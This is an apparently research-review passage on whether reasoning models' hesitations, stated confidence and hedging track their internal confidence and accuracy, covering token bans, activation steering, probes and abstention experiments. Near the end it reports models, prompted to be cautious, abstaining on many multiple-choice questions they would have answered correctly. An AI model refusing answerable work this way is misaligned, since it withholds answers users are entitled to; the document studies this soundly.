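Written doubts carry some information about errors. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely a distilled 32B DeepSeek-R1 model was to begin a paragraph of its draft with "Wait". The average probability was 25.8% in drafts that led to wrong answers and 15.4% in drafts that led to right ones.

"Wait" has more than one function. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, identified internal features that make "wait" more or less likely and linked them to different behaviours, including starting again, recalling facts, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. Hwang and colleagues report that in drafts that reach the right answer, the probability of that answer often jumps suddenly. A "wait" before the jump can lead to a correction, while after the jump the model is mostly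 rechecking an answer it has already found.

Most rechecking leaves the answer unchanged. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), three 32B models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1) answered five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The models proposed an answer about eight times per draft on average, but about 87% of drafts contained only one distinct answer. So at most around one draft in eight could have contained a useful change of answer, and a change can also go from right to wrong. This count excludes errors that a model corrects before it proposes its first answer.

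If most rechecking is redundant, removing it should save tokens without much loss of accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested this with NoWait, a method that sets the logits of words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "maybe" so low that the model almost never writes them.

| Model | AMC 2023 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
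| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The changes on AIME are small. Each year has 30 problems, so with five runs per problem, two percentage points is three attempts. The researchers also counted a draft as wrong if it reached the token limit before finishing, so shorter drafts could improve accuracy without better reasoning. NoWait doesn't remove self-correction completely, because a model can still reject a bad step without using any of the banned words.

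In some cases, accuracy fell when the model wrote less. Kimi-VL, a smaller model that reasons about images, wrote 60% less on one hard benchmark, and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

Hwang and colleagues found that a similar ban caused a larger loss on text problems. They suppressed words that were more common in drafts with wrong answers. Average accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. But the suppressed words included ordinary ones such as "if" and "in", so part of the loss may come from forcing the models into awkward sentences. Neither experiment measured whether the ban changed the calibration of stated confidence.

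Activation steering can change how often a model backtracks without banning any words. Cheng and colleagues paused each draft after a proposed answer and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a direction associated with confidence. Adding this direction made the model less likely to follow a proposed answer with a word such as "Wait" or "But", and subtracting it made such words more likely.

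Cheng and colleagues also steered the model continuously, starting from a proposed answer in the middle of a draft. Adding confidence led to 1,323 fewer tokens and about four fewer further proposals on average, while subtracting it led to 2,511 more tokens and nearly five more proposals. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, partly because they chose steering strengths that kept it stable. Still, the result suggests that the extra doubt mostly led to more checking but few corrections.

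Timing mattered when they steered whole drafts, as the next table shows. It gives average changes in length and accuracy over the five datasets.

| Model | Steering from the first token | Steering after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 15.2% shorter, −2.3 points | 7.1% shorter, −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.4% shorter, −0.4 points | 3.0% shorter, +0.4 points |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 32B | 20.0% shorter, −1.2 points | 10.4% shorter, −0.7 points |

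Adding confidence from the start lowered Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%. With the delay, its accuracy was 79.2%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model less likely to backtrack at steps where backtracking would have been useful. The delay didn't help the distilled DeepSeek model, which scored 63.3% on the same problems without steering, 60.8% with steering from the start and 58.3% with the delay.

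### Do hedges in the draft match the model's confidence?

People who read a model's draft may take its hesitations as a sign of how sure the model is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether that is justified. They split each draft into steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this score, D, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence in the step, C:

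faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

A step that sounds doubtful (0.4) when internal confidence is high (0.9) scores 0.5. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a model that is wrong, sounds certain and is internally certain gets a perfect score.

Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways. One used token probabilities, another combined token probabilities with the model's activations, and the third sampled ten continuations from the same point and counted how many were consistent with the original step. Across drafts, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the one based on repeated samples.

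The token-based estimate can also be misleading, because the model may assign high probability to the words "Wait, let me check" even when it is likely to abandon its current answer.

To isolate the effect of training on long drafts, they compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These results are for graduate-level exam questions and use the token-based estimate. The faithfulness score averages over the range of internal confidence the model shows.

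| Model | Median length in tokens | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 800 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Same, trained on reasoning | 7,300 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 800 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Same, trained on reasoning | 8,100 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The Llama model's wording became much less decisive after this training, although its estimated confidence rose slightly. Qwen's estimated confidence fell, but by much less than its decisiveness. Both models had apparently learned a hesitant style from DeepSeek-R1's drafts, so a reader who took every "hmm" as a sign of doubt would underestimate their confidence.

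Gani and colleagues tried two prompts, but neither fixed the mismatch. One asked for wording that reflected the model's confidence, and the other combined this request with the metacognitive system prompt described earlier. They tested both on models including QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1. Average faithfulness barely changed under all three estimates of internal confidence, although accuracy improved, most clearly with the combined prompt.

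## Activation steering of stated confidence

A steering vector can change stated confidence without changing the answers if it is applied in a run where the model has already answered or doesn't answer at all. Any change in calibration then comes from the confidence figures.

### How to make a steering vector

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, the token's activation. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to it. The usual recipe has four steps:

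1. Collect activations at one layer from cases where the model states high confidence and from cases where it states low confidence.
2. Average each group and subtract the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one.
3. Scale the difference to a chosen length.
4. Add it to the activations at that layer while the model generates text, or subtract it to push the other way.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares different versions of the same question to avoid mixing confidence with difficulty. The two would be mixed if the high-confidence cases were all easy questions and the low-confidence cases all hard ones.

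They used 11 prompt framings. Every framing asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve a problem, and told it not to solve it. Ten of them added a note, from one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong to one telling it to trust its reasoning. For each question q, Miao and Ungar took the activations h from the framings that produced a figure above 75% and from those that produced a figure below 25%, and calculated

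δ_q = mean(h, confidence above 75%) − mean(h, confidence below 25%)

The steering vector v is the average of δ_q over all questions with at least one figure in each group. During generation, each steered activation becomes

h′ = h + α × n × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the steering strength.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. On one question, the high-confidence average is (4, 6) and the low-confidence average is (2, 1), a difference of (2, 5). On another, the averages are (9, 5) and (5, 2), a difference of (4, 3). The steering vector is the average of these two differences, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If a typical activation has a length of 10, rescaling the steering vector to that length gives (6, 8), and steering at α = 0.5 adds half of that, (3, 4), to every activation. At α = 0.75, the added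 vector is three-quarters as long as a typical activation, which is a large change.

Comparing versions of one question removes its topic and difficulty from the vector. It can't control for the framing, though Miao and Ungar say it does, because a question's high and low figures come from different framings. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

### Turning stated confidence up and down

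Miao and Ungar tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows average stated confidence, in percent, at seven steering strengths. The models are base models unless marked otherwise.

| Model and questions | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
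|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Mistral, MATH | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MMLU, with the vector from MATH | 3.6 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 18.7 | 34.3 | 56.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, with the vector from the base model | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.8 |

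Steering has a graded, reversible effect, as expected if the vector controls stated confidence. Llama's stated confidence on MATH rises with each increase in steering strength, from 18.2% to 85.8%. Qwen's stated confidence changes much less on TruthfulQA.

The vector derived from MATH also moved stated confidence in the expected direction on the other three datasets for all three models, though Qwen's figures on MMLU moved only from 58.3% to 68.8%. So the vector isn't specific to mathematical notation.

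The size of the transfer effect is less certain than its direction. Without steering, Llama's average confidence on MMLU is 18.7% in the transfer experiment but 48.5% in the main one. Neither figure involves a steering vector, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way that the paper doesn't explain.

Vectors from base models also changed the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions, but less smoothly. A small negative push barely changed the instruction-tuned Llama's confidence, but one twice as large more than halved it. Developers who want a particular level of confidence would have to measure how confidence varies with steering strength in their own model.

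Steering also changes the stated confidence of larger models. In the three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues tested, steering downwards lowered the confidence rating by 3.3 to 5.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9, while steering upwards raised it by only 0.9 to 1.2 points. Many of the original ratings were already close to 9, which limited how far they could rise.

Steering could also produce these results by making certain outputs more likely, such as large numbers or the word "yes", without affecting any representation of confidence. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a test of this in Qwen3, using a direction meant to represent whether the model is on the right track. The researchers gave the model 400 unfinished solutions to AIME competition problems and asked whether each would probably reach the right answer. Positive steering raised the share of "yes" replies.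 When they inverted the question, the same steering lowered that share, whereas a simple preference for "yes" would have raised it again.

Cheng and colleagues similarly tested their direction by asking for confidence on a scale from 1 to 100 and in the words "low", "medium" and "high". The direction was robust to both changes. The directions they extracted from five datasets were also close to one another, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions.

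### Confidence and accuracy as separate directions

Miao and Ungar tested whether a model's stated confidence uses the information about correctness that a probe can read from its activations. They sampled 50 answers to each question and recorded the share that were correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this share from the model's activations under a prompt that asked only for the answer. A second probe predicted stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

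Each probe has a direction along which its prediction increases fastest. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions would typically be about this close to perpendicular.

Two probes with directions at right angles can still make related predictions, because the activations vary in correlated ways. Miao and Ungar checked for this by finding several predictive directions for each quantity and measuring the strongest correlation between the two sets. That correlation was 0.40 at one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most others. Removing the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. Stated confidence and accuracy are therefore mostly, but not completely, separate in this model.

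Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a related separation in two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Just after a model answers, its activations differ between answers it will later keep and answers it will withdraw. This difference is roughly orthogonal to the difference between right and wrong answers.

This separation helps explain why unsteered confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The main reason a uniform push can't fix it is simpler. If stated confidence depends on the activation through a linear readout w · h, steering changes the readout to

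w · h + α × n × (w · v) / ‖v‖

The second term is the same for every question, so it doesn't change the order of the confidence figures, even if v points exactly along the accuracy direction. The later layers of a real model aren't linear, so the order can change somewhat, and many figures can become tied at the top or bottom of the scale. Even then, the push contains no information about which answers are wrong.

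### A large gain in calibration from a uniform push

Shifting activations by the same vector for every answer can still greatly improve calibration. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. To build the vector, they replaced confident wrong answers with correct ones before asking for the rating. They averaged the change in activations over the cases where this substitution sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers. Then they subtracted a multiple of this average in the ten model components that contributed most to high confidence.

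These are the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

The best ECE is at 0.6, but the best Brier score is at 0.5. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so if calibration improved from 0.5 to 0.6 while the Brier score got worse, the stated confidences probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on a fifth of the questions and states 20% every time would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, almost the same as this model at 0.6. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether discrimination got worse.

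Platt scaling, which rescales the stated figures by fitting a two-parameter curve to labelled examples, did as well as steering, reducing ECE to 0.008 on half of the same questions. It can't change how the answers rank by confidence either. For Llama on MMLU, temperature scaling of the stated figures gave an ECE of 0.021, compared with 0.074 for the best steering strength. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that steering beats these methods, and present the result mainly as evidence that they found the components behind high stated confidence.

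Zhao and colleagues also tested whether those components respond to whether an answer is correct. In one example, Qwen wrongly gave a person's occupation as "architect". They replaced this answer with the correct one ("politician"), a paraphrase of it ("political leader"), another wrong occupation ("priest") or a nonsensical phrase ("board game"). Over many such questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high confidence by similar amounts (7.7 to 8.7 logits). They conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true".

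This conclusion applies to questions that Zhao and colleagues selected because the correct answer lowered confidence. They excluded others where it raised confidence, and in those they found a different set of components, with no overlap among the top ten. The model may therefore have some mechanism that responds to a correct answer, even if the one they steered doesn't.

### A separate strength for each question

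For stated confidence to follow accuracy, the steering has to depend on the question. Miao and Ungar do this in two stages. First, the accuracy probe uses the model's activations at the end of the question to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. They correct this estimate using questions with known success rates, and use the corrected estimate as the target confidence.

The second stage finds the strength that should produce the target confidence. On a separate set of questions, the researchers measured average stated confidence at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They could then look up the strength that matched any target. With the Llama figures on MATH above, a target of 71% needs a strength of about 0.5, and a target of 40% needs about −0.17, interpolating between 37.4% at −0.25 and 45.3% without steering.

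They steered the model at this strength while it rated itself, and averaged 50 ratings per question. The model solved the problems in separate runs without steering.

| Base model, on MATH | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction | Average gap per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times | 20.2 → 10.5 points |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times | 40.0 → 9.3 points |
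| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times | 36.9 → 11.8 points |

The improvement of 4 to 7 times stated in the paper's text doesn't match its results. The last column shows the average gap between the stated confidence on a question and the share of its 50 solutions that were right. This measure is stricter than ECE because errors in opposite directions can't cancel out, and it also improved for all three models.

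All the new information about accuracy comes from the probe. Steering only makes the model output the probe's estimate, so a developer with access to the activations could show users that estimate directly and skip the 50 steered ratings. Miao and Ungar don't report the ECE of the probe's own estimates, so we can't tell whether steering loses some of their accuracy. Steering is more useful if the confidence has to appear in the model's own words, although this experiment used a separate run that produced only a number.

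The calibration results also cover only one dataset, and the models seem to have solved few of its problems. Qwen's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.750. If they were overconfident throughout, at most a quarter of the model's answers were correct. When most answers are wrong, a low stated confidence on every question gives fairly good calibration. Reporting AUROC or a comparison with this baseline would have made the result easier to interpret.

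The comparison with SteerConf, the prompting method that combines five framings, has a similar weakness because it used base models, which follow instructions less reliably than the chat models SteerConf was designed for. SteerConf reduced ECE to 0.243 for Mistral and 0.195 for Qwen but raised it to 0.463 for Llama.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured AUROC in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct solve mathematics problems and then answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was confident. It answered "yes" on 97.5% of the problems. A probe used the activations after the answer to estimate the probability that a "yes" was wrong. If the estimate was at least 50%, the software strengthened or weakened the output of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) by an amount that depended on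 the estimate.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | ECE | AUROC | Confident errors changed to "no" | Confident right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.665 | | |
| Fixed steering vector | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Probe-controlled, at the last token before the rating | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Probe-controlled, at the five tokens before that one | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |

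The rise in AUROC shows that confidence became a better indicator of errors. But as in the two-stage method, the probe was trained on answers labelled right or wrong. All the questions came from one mathematics dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work on other subjects.

The fixed vector may have done so badly because it was too weak. Li and colleagues scaled it to a length of 1 and multiplied it by at most 8, without adjusting for the length of the activations. The probe-controlled method was less effective in Gemma3-4B because that model's activations separated confident errors from confident right answers less clearly. The best version in that model changed 52.5% of confident errors to "no" and raised AUROC from 0.768 to 0.817.

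So far, steering a model along a direction that a probe uses to predict correctness has not produced more right answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that uniform steering on medical questions lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, partly by pushing answers towards one option. More targeted versions had almost no effect, even though a probe could rank right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.716. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Steering along a correctness direction changed the probability the model assigned to its own answer but didn't make the correct answer more likely.

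### Solving and rating in one run

Miao and Ungar had the model solve problems and rate its confidence separately because combining the tasks changed how it represented confidence. They compared the direction from low to high stated confidence with the direction from low to high accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Steering confidence upwards in these combined runs also made the solutions less accurate, though Miao and Ungar don't report by how much.

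They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the effort of working on a hard problem makes the model more confident. But with their combined prompt, the model gives its rating before its solution, so it hasn't written any reasoning at that point. Any interference from reasoning must therefore come from the model preparing to solve the problem. The two cosine values also come from different layers, so the difference between them exaggerates the change at any one layer.

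Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work on an answer before rating it, were usually better calibrated than non-reasoning models. The previous result therefore doesn't mean that reasoning before a rating is harmful.

### Where stated confidence is stored

Steering can also show where in the text a model forms its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines whether the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, or computes it while processing the answer and stores the result for later.

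Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B on trivia. The prompt contains the question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, ending with a colon. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later request. Steering at the line break still changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token just before the answer, whose activations determine how the answer begins.

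The researchers then swapped activations between questions. Inserting the activation at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

A further experiment blocked attention between particular tokens. When the final colon couldn't attend to the question or the answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than when it couldn't attend to an irrelevant token. When it couldn't attend to the line break after the answer, the rating changed in about 21% of cases. These results suggest that the model stores its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it later.

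The model probably also stores information about its confidence outside the line break, since most ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked it. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information reached the colon through the many tokens in between. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for the most part, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Disrupting the line break alone did little in Magistral, apparently because the model also stored this information throughout its written reasoning.

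The stored confidence contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, while the model's activations at the line break explained 38%. But the additional information didn't make the ratings better at identifying errors than the answer's average token probability (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

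The token position where a steering vector is added matters as well as the layer. Adding the vector just after the answer can change the model's stored confidence without changing the answer, which is already written. Asking for confidence before an answer may also measure something different from asking after it. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the model rated its chances before answering, so it had no answer to evaluate.

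### Matching hedges to disagreement between answers

Steering can change how much a model hedges as well as the numerical confidence it states. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had another language model score how uncertain each answer sounded. They took the average activations for the questions with the least certain-sounding answers and subtracted the average for those with the most certain-sounding answers. Adding the resulting vector, which they call the verbal uncertainty feature, made models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A vector computed from TriviaQA had the same effect on two other sets of factual questions.

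This vector compares different questions, so unlike the one from Miao and Ungar, it may include some information about difficulty. To decide how strongly to apply it, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and set the strength to

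α = entropy − hedging score

with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum. If entropy is 0.8 and the hedging score is 0.1, the strength is 0.7. If the model already hedges as much as its answers disagree, the strength is 0. The method can therefore add doubt but never remove it, and it applies the push only when a separate detector flags an answer as a likely error.

The table shows averages over three sets of factual questions. A confident error is a wrong answer with little hedging. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers were confident errors.

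| Instruction-tuned model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

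Confident errors fell by a relative 29.6% on average across the four models. Of the confident errors that the method removed in the smaller Llama model, about a third became hedged errors and most of the rest became refusals. In Qwen, most of the removed errors became hedged errors. Ji and colleagues wanted more nuanced wording instead of outright refusal, and by that standard the method worked better in Qwen.

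The added doubt fell mainly on wrong answers. In the smaller Llama model, refusals rose by 8.8 percentage points, while right answers fell by 2.1. If the new refusals had replaced answers at random, about 60% of them would have replaced right answers, but only about a quarter did. As with the probes, this selectivity comes from a signal outside the steering vector, here the disagreement between sampled answers and the error detector. The method won't add much doubt to an error the model repeats in every sample.

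In a control experiment on the smaller Llama model, Ji and colleagues replaced the vector with random ones and applied them to the same flagged answers. The results suggest that the vector's specific direction was not always essential.

| Questions | No steering | Random vector | Verbal uncertainty feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
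| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

Random vectors produced about three-quarters of the reduction in confident errors on TriviaQA, and around 40% or less on the other two datasets. So disturbing the model when its answer is probably wrong somewhat reduces confident errors by itself, but the verbal uncertainty feature clearly reduces them further on harder questions.

Sampling several answers takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also tried probes that predict both entropy and hedging from the question alone. The probes worked less well, lowering the smaller Llama model's confident error rate on PopQA to 29.7%, compared with 21.6% with sampling.

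### Individual features for uncertainty

A single steering vector can combine several properties that vary together. A transcoder breaks a layer's computation into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, and only a few are active at a time. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used transcoders to look for features that make Qwen3-4B express uncertainty.

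The model read short stories with a clear logical answer. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one, so it might be in the blue box or the red one. If it isn't in the red box either, it must be in the blue one. In 300 stories where the answer was uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know" and 80% when it had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5.

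They selected 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and also pushed the model towards words such as "might". Increasing the activity of these features had very different effects on the three kinds of error:

| Form of the answer | Errors corrected | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sentence | 32 of 34 | 2.5 times normal activity |
| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 | 3 times |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 1 of 241 | 3 times |

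The features also produced "I don't know", so they were not specific to the words "might" and "could". They worked to some extent in other languages too. Accuracy on uncertain stories rose from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese.

Ratings hardly changed because the model gave the top score an average probability of 95% in the cases it got wrong. The features would have had to overcome a large difference in logits to make another score more likely. The vector from Miao and Ungar changed numerical confidence much more easily, but they built it from numerical ratings and tested it on other models with a 100-point scale. A vector that makes one form of doubt more common may have little effect on another, so a developer should test the form that users will see.

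Mazzaccara and colleagues also switched off the 20 uncertainty features in stories where the model had correctly expressed doubt, and the share of correct responses fell to 0%. Switching off the 20 strongest certainty features in the certain stories had no effect, and neither did switching off random features. They conclude that Qwen3-4B asserts things by default and expresses doubt only when a small group of features overrides that default. On this account, overconfidence occurs when the override is too weak.

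The correction experiments increased the features' activity only on answers already known to be wrong. A deployed system wouldn't have this information, and the same increase could add "might" to statements that are certain. Another experiment applied the features to every item in a different task, which asked whether someone could do various probable and improbable things. Answers about improbable events became more uncertain as the strength increased. Answers about probable events also shifted, from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", though those that were very certain stayed that way.

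## How internal confidence decides between answering and abstaining

Steering can change the confidence a model reports, but a model could report 40% confidence and still answer every question. Kumaran and colleagues let a model choose between answering and abstaining to test whether its confidence also affects its behavior. Their study is the strongest evidence that it does.

They gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen 80B. (They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.) The models had to answer with a single number and no written reasoning. The study had four phases:

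1. The model picks one of the four options and cannot abstain. The researchers record the token probability of its choice, then ask in a separate run how confident it is.
2. The model sees the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. Gemma answers 500 of these questions while the researchers steer its activations towards high or low confidence.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated threshold.

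The main measure of confidence is the token probability from phase 1, which has no option to abstain, after temperature scaling. In the later phases, the option to abstain takes probability away from the other four options, so confidence measured there would partly reflect the decision it is supposed to predict.

### A soft threshold

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a process with two stages. The model first forms a confidence C in its best answer, and then compares C with a threshold T:

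P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When C equals T, the model abstains half the time. The parameter τ sets how gradually the abstention rate changes around that point. A small τ makes T a strict cut-off, while a large τ gives confidence little influence. Kumaran and colleagues call τ the policy temperature, but it is unrelated to sampling temperature.

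T and τ come from a logistic regression, P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × C), where β_C is negative because a model abstains less when its confidence C is higher. The coefficients give T = −β₀/β_C and τ = 1/|β_C|. Some versions of the regression also include question difficulty.

For GPT-4o in phase 2, they put the threshold at about 77% and τ at about 20 percentage points. The formula then gives these probabilities:

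| Confidence | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|
| 37% | 88% |
| 57% | 73% |
| 77% | 50% |
| 97% | 27% |

By this estimate, GPT-4o would abstain on more than a quarter of the questions where it was almost certain. The threshold is less certain than the general shape of the curve. The regression that uses confidence alone (β₀ = 2.746, β_C = −4.871) puts it at 56% instead of 77%.

### What happened when models could abstain

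The phase 2 prompt encouraged caution by telling the model that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question had a correct option.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained in phase 2 | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
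| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

(The accuracy on answered questions comes from each model's shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those shares.)

All four models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer, but the gains were small relative to the number of questions they declined. GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer and 300 right when it could abstain. If its answers were otherwise the same in both phases, it abstained on about 337 questions it would have got right and about 229 it would have got wrong. For DeepSeek, the figures were about 539 and 281. These are estimates, because a model's preferred option sometimes changed between phases.

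Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted abstention better than the other factors they tested. In GPT-4o, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The standardized effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or its similarity to text retrieved from Wikipedia.

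Some of those alternatives were measured poorly. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which then received a score of zero. The measure of topic and wording kept only 23% of the variance in the original representation. A model could therefore be responding to features of a question that these measures missed.

Confidence also left much of the behaviour unexplained. The regression with confidence alone scored 0.106 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Gemma's activations just before it answered in phase 1 contain some of the missing information. After the researchers accounted for token probability and stated confidence, the remaining signal still predicted whether Gemma would abstain in phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this signal represents.

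### Steering Gemma towards answering or abstaining

Low confidence and abstention could be correlated because they share a cause. Unfamiliar wording, for example, might lower a model's confidence and separately make it abstain. Phase 3 tests for this by changing the activations directly while keeping the question the same.

The steering vector is the difference between Gemma's average activations on two sets of 25 questions. Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining in one set and only weakly in the other. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector shouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also balanced the option numbers Gemma chose in each set. The vectors they added were at most 6% as long as a typical activation, much shorter than those Miao and Ungar used to change stated confidence.

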